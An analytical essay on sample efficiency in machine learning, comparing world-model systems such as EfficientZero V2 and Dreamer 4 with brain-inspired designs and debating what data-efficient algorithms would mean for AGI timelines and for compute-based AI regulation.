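EfficientZero V2 trains several small networks together. One compresses the screen into a short description, and another predicts how an action would change that description and what reward would follow. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates the total future reward. Before each move in an Atari game, the program picks eight candidate actions and runs 16 short simulations, giving more of them to the candidates that look best. It then trains its networks to reproduce the results of this search, which improves their initial predictions.

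The program also re-evaluates old experience. It may have overrated a move early in training, so it searches again from the same position with its latest networks. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps. With the same amount of play, the program scored 61,810 in the game Asterix when it estimated future rewards partly by fresh search, and 26,023 when it relied only on the rewards that had followed in the recorded game.

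The test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

| Program | Learns a model to plan with? | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | No | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| EfficientZero, first version | Yes | 1.95 | 1.09 |
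| BBF | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. Its five best games accounted for about two thirds of its total, and in the other 21 it averaged roughly the human score. In Breakout, it scored nearly 14 times as high as the human player on this scale. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points and the human scored 69,571. It scored no points in Freeway.

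Rewards are rare in some of the games the program did badly at, and it can't plan towards a reward it has never found. A person who sees a road and a chicken already has a good idea of what to try. The LessWrong post attributes most of the failures to a lack of this background knowledge, which seems right, since better planning helps little when the program doesn't know what to aim for.

BBF doesn't plan in a learned model, yet its mean score was close to EfficientZero V2's, and it beat EfficientZero V2 in ten games. This makes it harder to attribute the whole data saving to planning. BBF uses a bigger network and more updates per step, a trade of computation for data that Rybkin and colleagues measured in control tasks. EfficientZero V2 uses fewer parameters and fewer updates, but it also runs a search. Both learn more from two hours of play by using more computation.

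### Counting the imagined steps

Wang and colleagues don't report FLOP or training time for the Atari games, but the settings in their paper allow a rough count of the imagined steps. The program makes 100,000 moves and imagines 16 steps before each, or 1.6 million in all. It also makes one update per move, on a batch of 256 stored positions. If it searches again once from each of these, it imagines another 410 million steps, which brings the total to about 4,100 imagined steps for each real one. The true number could be several times higher, because the program trains on a short sequence from each position and may search at every point along it.

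The paper does report computation for one task, making a simulated figure run. EfficientZero V2 used 4.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per decision, and a rival program, TD-MPC2, used 3.6 × 10¹⁰, about 770 times as many. But the two took a similar time to train, at 2.7 and 3.3 hours per 100,000 steps on a server with eight graphics cards. TD-MPC2 scored higher on the task, with 781 points to EfficientZero V2's 657.

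The difference in FLOP covers only choosing moves. If searching again from a remembered position takes as much computation as choosing a move, the repeated searches take 256 times as much computation as the decisions. Over 100,000 steps, the repeated searches use about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the network updates add more. The low figure per decision matters for running the finished program on a robot, but it is a poor guide to how much computation training takes.

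Wang and colleagues also found that the program's lead over its rivals narrowed as all of them got more experience. Someone who can generate plenty of experience with a simulator that takes little compute to run might therefore do as well with a simpler method.

### Diamonds from recordings

In the video game Minecraft, a player has to find wood, make tools, and mine stone and iron before they can dig up a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A program called DreamerV3 learned to do it from scratch. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every copy of the program found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play.

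Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, along with the keys they pressed. It first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's action. Then it learned to copy the players and to recognise when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predicted video, starting from moments in the recordings.

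The researchers compared it with OpenAI's VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, and with several simpler programs. Each program had 1,000 one-hour attempts, starting each one with nothing in a new world.

| Program | Hours of recordings | Made a wooden pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 270,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copying players | 2,541 | 34% | 0% | 0% |
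| Copying, with instructions | 2,541 | 87% | 0.6% | 0% |
| The same, starting from the world model | 2,541 | 97% | 17% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 2,541 | 97% | 29% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 did far better than VPT with about a hundredth of the data. But the second row shows that a program with no world model also beat VPT with the smaller dataset. VPT learned from videos in which another program had guessed the key presses, while the simpler programs had the real key presses and trained on the most relevant parts. Much of the hundredfold saving therefore came from better data and a more modern method of copying.

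The last two rows give a fairer measure of imagined practice. With no new recordings, it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29% and produced the only diamonds, in seven of 1,000 attempts. The researchers had also worked out the order of the tasks, from collecting logs to mining the diamond, and prompted the program to follow it during the test.

Dreamer 4 used almost twice as many hours of gameplay as its predecessor, though its version of the game was harder, with full-size images and no shortcuts for crafting. But it needed less live experience, which matters for robots because they could break something while learning by trial and error.

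In a further experiment, the researchers trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the key presses for only 100 of them. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, it kept 85% and 100% of the benefit of having all the key presses. This is promising for robotics, because a robot's own recordings could perhaps serve as those 100 hours, with cheap video supplying the rest.

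Hafner and colleagues don't report how many frames the program imagined or how much computation training took. They say they used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, but not for how long. The computation for a single frame is easier to estimate. The part of the network that predicts video has 1.6 billion parameters, represents each frame with 256 tokens and makes four passes to generate it. At two FLOP per parameter per token per pass, imagining a frame takes about 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP, about a third more than the roughly 2.5 × 10¹² needed to train once on a recorded frame.

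At 20 frames per second, an hour of imagined play takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Imagining as many hours as the recordings contain would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but Dreamer 4 may have trained on far fewer or far more imagined hours. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether it used more or less computation than VPT, so calling it more efficient overall would be a guess.

### Should imagined experience count?

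Byrnes argues that comparisons with people should include imagined experience. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed 40 million games. Byrnes says it would be interesting if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, but the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns.

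If imagined steps count as play, EfficientZero V2 needs far more than two hours of play to learn a game. At the speed of real play, its 410 million imagined steps would last about 7,600 hours, or more than ten months without a break. A person who has played for two hours has not had time to imagine that much play.

People might, however, imagine much faster than they act. A commenter on the post suggested that most human simulation might be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real life, though Byrnes doesn't find this plausible. People also skip details. Someone planning a journey can imagine "take the train" as a single step, while EfficientZero V2 has to simulate every press of the joystick.

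A roboticist can still count only the real steps. But Byrnes's point is a good one for comparisons with the brain, because a learner that needs ten months of imagined practice isn't learning the way a person does in an afternoon.

But many imagined steps don't necessarily require much computation. In the running task, all the repeated searches together took about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the estimate above. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain does that much in just over a second. Each imagined step is a pass through a tiny network that models only one simulated figure. Counting such steps as human experience is as misleading as ignoring them. Total computation is a better basis for comparison, but unfortunately few of these papers report it.

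### Systems said to save both

Three systems from 2025 have attracted attention because they seem to need less data and less computation.

Monty comes from the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the brain-research company Numenta. It is based on a theory that each small column of the cortex learns complete models of objects. Monty moves a sensor over an object and stores what it detects at each location, much as a person might explore a cup with a fingertip. Storing an observation takes far less arithmetic than adjusting millions of parameters over many passes. In tests on 77 simulated household objects, the project reported that Monty learned from few views and used orders of magnitude less computation than a vision transformer, a standard type of image network. Monty therefore saved both data and computation, but only for recognising a fixed set of rigid objects, while the same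 transformer design can also learn to label photographs or read handwriting.

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, learns to play simple video games. It represents the screen as a few moving objects, adds a new component to its model when it encounters something unfamiliar, and updates its estimates by the rules of probability instead of backpropagation. VERSES gave it 10,000 steps in each of ten games, a tenth of the Atari allowance. It matched or beat DreamerV3 and BBF with a much smaller model and faster updates, though it also has to plan by simulating future moves. VERSES designed the games, which consist of plain coloured shapes that move in simple ways. AXIOM's built-in assumptions closely fit such games, so part of its advantage comes from knowledge that the other two models had to learn.

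The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the startup Sapient Intelligence, pairs a network that updates quickly with one that updates slowly, loosely following brain regions that work at different speeds. It has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. Its tests included ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Sapient reported a score of 40%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden.

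ARC Prize then changed the model one part at a time to see which parts mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of the original model, so the brain-like structure contributed little. A loop in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer contributed much more.

The count of 1,000 examples also leaves out altered copies. Sapient made up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and recolouring it, so the model trained on something like a million examples. The copies were essential, though thirty per puzzle would have been enough to come within about four points of the best score. The training set also included the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. A model trained on those alone still scored 31% on the public puzzles, compared with 41% for the full training set. The model had therefore mostly learned to solve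 the particular puzzles whose examples it had trained on, and had learned much less about puzzles in general.

Later in 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung removed the two-speed structure. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model kept the loop of revisions, had only 7 million parameters and scored about 45%. Small networks can evidently do well on such puzzles with little data, but not because of the two-speed structure taken from the brain.

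### Data and computation compared

In the next table, the figures for predictive coding and for imagined steps are the estimates made above.

| System | Data saved | Computation per sample | Total computation | Breadth of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding, Song and colleagues | Fewer errors from small image sets | About 40 times backpropagation, if it settles fully | Higher, unless it needs 40 times fewer presentations | Sorting small images, simple control |
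| μPC, 128 layers | None shown | About 86 times backpropagation | Savings left to future work | Digits and clothing |
| EfficientZero V2 | Beats the human score in 15 of 26 games after two hours | About 4,100 imagined steps per real step | Not reported for Atari | One Atari game at a time |
| Dreamer 4 | 100 times less than VPT, partly from better data | 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per imagined frame | Not reported | One game |
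| Monty | Learns from few views | Very low | Much lower than a vision transformer | 77 objects |
| AXIOM | Learns within 10,000 steps | Faster updates than DreamerV3, plus planning | No overall FLOP comparison | Ten simple games |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | About 1,000 original puzzles | Up to 1,000 copies of each, with repeated revisions | No overall FLOP comparison | Logic and grid puzzles |

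Monty and AXIOM have the best claim to saving both data and computation, and they also have the narrowest tasks. The narrowness probably helps, because designers who know in advance that the world consists of rigid objects or coloured shapes can build that in, leaving the system less to learn and calculate. It's much harder to say what they should build in for language.

None of these results concerns language. The clearest case of a language model that saved both data and computation is still the warm-up on cellular automata, which copied nothing from the brain. The LessWrong post argues that learning rules based on the brain are unlikely to do better on today's chips. The brain's rules evolved for slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with their neighbours, and they have no obvious advantage on hardware without those limits. This argument is reasonable for computation but weaker for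 data, since Song and colleagues' results suggest that a local rule can also reduce interference.

The post's author is more hopeful about learned world models, and gives about a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with a few ordinary improvements and around two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. The program would need more than a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware has. Here too, the expected saving is in data, and it would require a much larger network.

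Language models are already trained with reinforcement learning, but mostly without a learned model of the world to plan in. This makes sense when the task is to write a program, because running the real program usually takes less computation than having a huge network predict the result, and it is always more accurate. A learned world model would be more useful where real results are slow to arrive, as when the language model has to choose an experiment that takes weeks. The world model would need to cover far more than one video game, and nobody has yet demonstrated one broad enough for a language model to train and plan in.

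## Would an algorithm that needs less data overtake language models?

People who agree that humans learn from much less data than language models do still disagree about what this implies. Steven Byrnes expects someone to discover an algorithm that could train human-level AI on a home computer. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, thinks human-level AI is a long way off because nobody knows how to make machines learn so efficiently. Dwarkesh Patel thinks language models can do much valuable work without learning as efficiently as humans. Each conclusion also depends on an assumption about computation, the pace of research or the kind of work people pay for.

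### Human-level AI on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can work out unfamiliar things for itself, as people do. One of his tests is whether an AI could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different algorithm, modelled on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as one learning algorithm that handles vision, language and planning. He infers that there is a fairly simple, general learning method that nobody has found yet.

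Byrnes guesses that AGI working at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU), and that a similar card could train it from scratch. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Byrnes bases this conclusion more on his estimate of how much computation the brain does than on sample efficiency, which he wrote in a comment isn't his main reason. The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on that estimate. It assumes 30 years of experience and a card that can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the Nvidia RTX 4090 from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

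| Computation needed to match the brain | FLOP for 30 years | Training time on one card at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10²⁴ | 380 years |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper limit | 10²³ | 38 years |
| 10¹² FLOP/s, after Byrnes's hundredfold reduction | 10²¹ | 4.6 months |

Byrnes thinks training on a single card might take many months, which fits only the last row. That row depends on his hundredfold reduction, which he doesn't justify. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full speed, ten would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in just over three weeks.

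Sample efficiency determines the 30 years in the calculation. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes assumes that an algorithm like the brain's would need about as much experience as a brain does. If it needed a hundred lifetimes, every training time in the table would be a hundred times longer. His conclusion therefore depends on the premises that one lifetime of experience is enough and that each second of it takes little computation. The number of words a child hears supports the first premise but has no bearing on the second.

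Memory could also be a problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming card. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes also came to think that a learner benefits from much more storage than its final knowledge takes up, because it can keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence later supports one. If so, training could need far more memory than running the finished program. Byrnes reports that the researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would need around 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes stands by his own estimate, but many companies could afford even Cannell's.

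### Does closing the gap take more computation?

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), the LessWrong post discussed earlier, Samuel Knoche disagrees with Byrnes about what the gap implies. Knoche attributes the gap to the knowledge people bring to a task, the size of the brain, built-in drives and learning from imagined experience. Most ways of giving a machine these advantages use more computation on each real example, as when a program replays its experience, plans several moves ahead or writes its own training text.

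Knoche accepts that some methods save both data and computation, such as the warm-up on cellular automata. Developers had little reason to look for ways to save data while text was plentiful, so other easy gains may remain. But once developers have used these up, Knoche expects further data savings to require more computation. On this view, the gap isn't evidence for an undiscovered algorithm that would reduce both data and computation by orders of magnitude. Knoche thinks training AGI probably takes at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU could provide.

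This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the word count alone that training would take little compute. If known causes can account for the gap, the gap doesn't show that an unknown algorithm exists. But a survey of known methods can't rule one out. Before anyone noticed that the switch problem was a system of equations, a survey of ways to search through the possible sets would not have revealed a shortcut. Knoche concedes that the expectation of higher computation may come from a failure to imagine other algorithms.

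Byrnes replied with the driving example, in which no general learning algorithm can learn to drive competently from the same experience a human gets. He anticipated and rejected the objection that a suitable method already exists but needs too much computation to be practical. Knoche answered that researchers do lack some ideas about learned world models, but that the missing method will probably need more computation in some form. Neither can point to a working algorithm, so the exchange does not settle how much computation such a method would need.

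Byrnes also concedes that one could consistently view the brain as a gigantic language model whose size explains its sample efficiency. He doesn't believe it, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and don't learn by copying text as language models do. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the standard type of language model. These differences suggest that the brain uses a different algorithm, but they don't show that it uses less computation.

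### Is human-level AI a long way off?

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency among six problems researchers must solve before AGI is possible. The others are planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalising to unfamiliar situations, and reliability. Bouchard's example of poor data efficiency is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play, and then played against itself for far longer than any human lifetime.

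Bouchard concludes from the lack of progress on these problems that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and considers it futile to guess whether it is 30 or 120 years away. The argument holds only if AGI requires something close to human data efficiency and researchers won't find a way to achieve that soon. The size of the gap in data efficiency doesn't support either premise. Researchers could close a large gap with a single insight, or might work for decades on a small one.

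Knoche originally described Byrnes and Bouchard as reaching nearly opposite conclusions, but changed the sentence after Byrnes objected that their views sounded compatible. Both think current algorithms lack something fundamental, and Byrnes's forecast of 5 to 25 years overlaps with Bouchard's. They differ more over what would happen after the discovery. Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, it may take no more than 30 person-years of further research to make it superintelligent, meaning much better than people at working out almost anything.

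Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years, but he cites wheels on suitcases to show that a simple, valuable idea can still take a long time to find. He expects people to discover the algorithm, using language models as research tools much as they use search engines and programming libraries.

According to Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether models that learn inefficiently can do this. It may be harder than automating mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, but a new learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments that may be slow or misleading at small scale. Byrnes says he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, since his main concern is the world that follows it.

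### Earning money without human sample efficiency

Patel accepts that people are on a different scaling curve from language models, but doesn't think AI companies have to reach that curve to make money, because they can spread the cost of training over many uses. This argument depends on much valuable work consisting of tasks common enough to repay the cost of training.

Knoche goes further, arguing that rapid automation would be possible even if machines always needed a hundred times as much data as people. In Knoche's view, people would keep an economic advantage where automating a task costs more than their wages and the task changes faster than developers can train models for it. So a new algorithm could be much more sample-efficient than language models and still not replace them in most of the work they already do. To compete for that work, it would have to be cheaper or produce better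 results, because customers wouldn't care how much text it was trained on.

### Three possible algorithms

Suppose a language model takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, and three inventors each find a way to match its performance. The table uses the earlier assumption that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. The training sets and savings are also made up for illustration.

| Method | Distinct tokens | Training FLOP | Cost of computation |
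|---|---|---|---|
| Existing language model | 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁵ | $50 million |
| Saves data but costs more | 200 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million |
| Saves both | 200 billion | 5 × 10²² | $50,000 |
| Saves only computation | 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |

#### Saving data at a higher cost

Q Labs, which runs the Slowrun contest, is trying to train models on less data by using more computation. It argues that data will eventually limit intelligence because the supply of computation grows much faster than the supply of data. Using an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, Q Labs showed that extra computation can make up for less data at small scale, but the ensemble required a lot of it.

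In the table, this kind of method uses an extra 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to save almost 20 trillion tokens, which is worthwhile if text costs more than about $23 per million tokens. A developer who can still find good web text for almost nothing is better off training in the usual way. Once the text runs out, the developer with the most chips gains most from the new method, because a rival who can't afford $500 million has to keep using the old one.

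Investors in Flapping Airplanes think this point has already arrived. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* argues that AI companies have run out of internet text and that data now limits progress more than computation does. Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens makes this doubtful for text in general, although it could be true for a developer who overtrains heavily. The case is stronger for specialised data. TBPN reports that the founders hope data-efficient models could be adapted to businesses with little data of their own. In January, the lab had 11 people and was putting off finding customers so it could focus on research.

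Such businesses may still be able to afford a method that uses a lot of computation. The method in the table uses 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token. If a hospital trained a model further on 100 million tokens of its own records at the same rate, it would use 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs $250,000. Having the most chips is therefore a much bigger advantage for someone training a general model from scratch than for someone with a narrow problem and little data.

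#### Saving both

Stanciuc describes Flapping Airplanes as trying to reduce both data and computation, but co-founder Aidan Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be larger, which makes the reduction in computation less certain. *Headroom for AI development* argues more confidently that both can fall, citing advanced abilities that machines or brains achieve with much less data or computation than today's transformers and training methods require.

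At $50,000, thousands of groups could train the model in the table. Ten H100s running at full speed would finish in about two months. Byrnes expects a similar world, in which tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligent system once the method was known.

Large companies wouldn't necessarily lose their lead, because they could copy the algorithm and run it with a thousand times more computation. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates, from the training of the board-game program AlphaGo Zero, that going from a skilled human level to well beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more computation. If the new algorithm behaved similarly, a company with a large data centre could have a much more capable system than a group with ten chips.

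The commenter also expects early versions of the algorithm to be inefficient, and so thinks somebody would get one working on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had considered this objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He argues that researchers try far more ideas on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or university group might discover the algorithm and then bring it to human level on its existing equipment.

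The lab Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in its first year, which supports the commenter's view. The inventors of a promising algorithm probably wouldn't have to work with ten chips for long unless they kept it secret. But Byrnes also has an argument that doesn't depend on who comes first. If a small group's system could design a dangerous virus, it would still be a threat even if a company had a better system. The company would have to use its system to protect everyone else, and Byrnes doubts that large organisations would do this reliably.

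#### Saving only computation

A method that needs the same 20 trillion tokens but a tenth of the computation would be useful to nearly everyone who trains language models. Small developers could match last year's best models for less money, and large ones would probably keep their budgets and train better models. But if the method still learns by predicting the same text, it is an improved language model, so adopting it wouldn't mean language models had been overtaken.

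Cheaper computation would also make text run out sooner. A compute-optimal developer who got ten times as much computation from the same budget would want about 3.2 times as much text. With training sets doubling every year, the shortage would arrive a little under two years earlier. An algorithm that saves data would then be more valuable, even if it used more computation.

### What laws based on computation would miss

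Legislators have used training computation to decide which models need extra oversight, because developers can estimate it before training. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold for the strictest duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, set one at 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table applies both thresholds to the example.

| Method | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
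|---|---|---|---|
| Existing language model | 5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Saves data but costs more | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Saves both | 5 × 10²² | No | No |
| Saves only computation | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Although all four models are equally capable, a regulator who looked only at computation would treat the one that used the most as the most dangerous. If Knoche is right that saving data usually takes more computation, both laws would apply to new data-efficient models at least as readily as to existing ones. Knoche therefore expects limits on training computation to remain useful.

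Byrnes estimates that AGI would need 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. A regulator could lower the thresholds, but would then have to supervise many ordinary models. The 2.5-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines, for example, used nine times as much computation as Byrnes's estimate for AGI. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, but only if it knows the model exists. Byrnes considers ten H100s almost impossible to track, and thinks that knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only a little.

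Even without a brain-like algorithm, ordinary progress in compute efficiency creates the same problem more gradually. Faisal reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold may therefore already miss some of the strongest models, depending on how a developer counts later stages of training.

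Even a threshold that covers every large training run doesn't control what happens to the finished model. Knoche is much less confident about the computation needed to run AGI than about the computation needed to train it, and thinks a trained model might fit on a consumer GPU. Byrnes expects such a model's parameters to leak eventually. People with modest equipment could then train it further, which he thinks would be about as risky as training one from scratch.

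Regulators could test what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. This would treat the four models in the example alike, but a brain-like system might be harder to test than a language model. Byrnes expects it to keep learning after its release, so it could fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn that skill a month later. Comparing pretraining loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposes, would work only for systems that learn to predict text.

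Regulating the research itself looks even harder. Much of the work that worries Byrnes consists of small-model experiments that researchers publish openly, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to restrict it. He also complains that public campaigns against large language models can help the people looking for a replacement by letting them present their work as the safer alternative.
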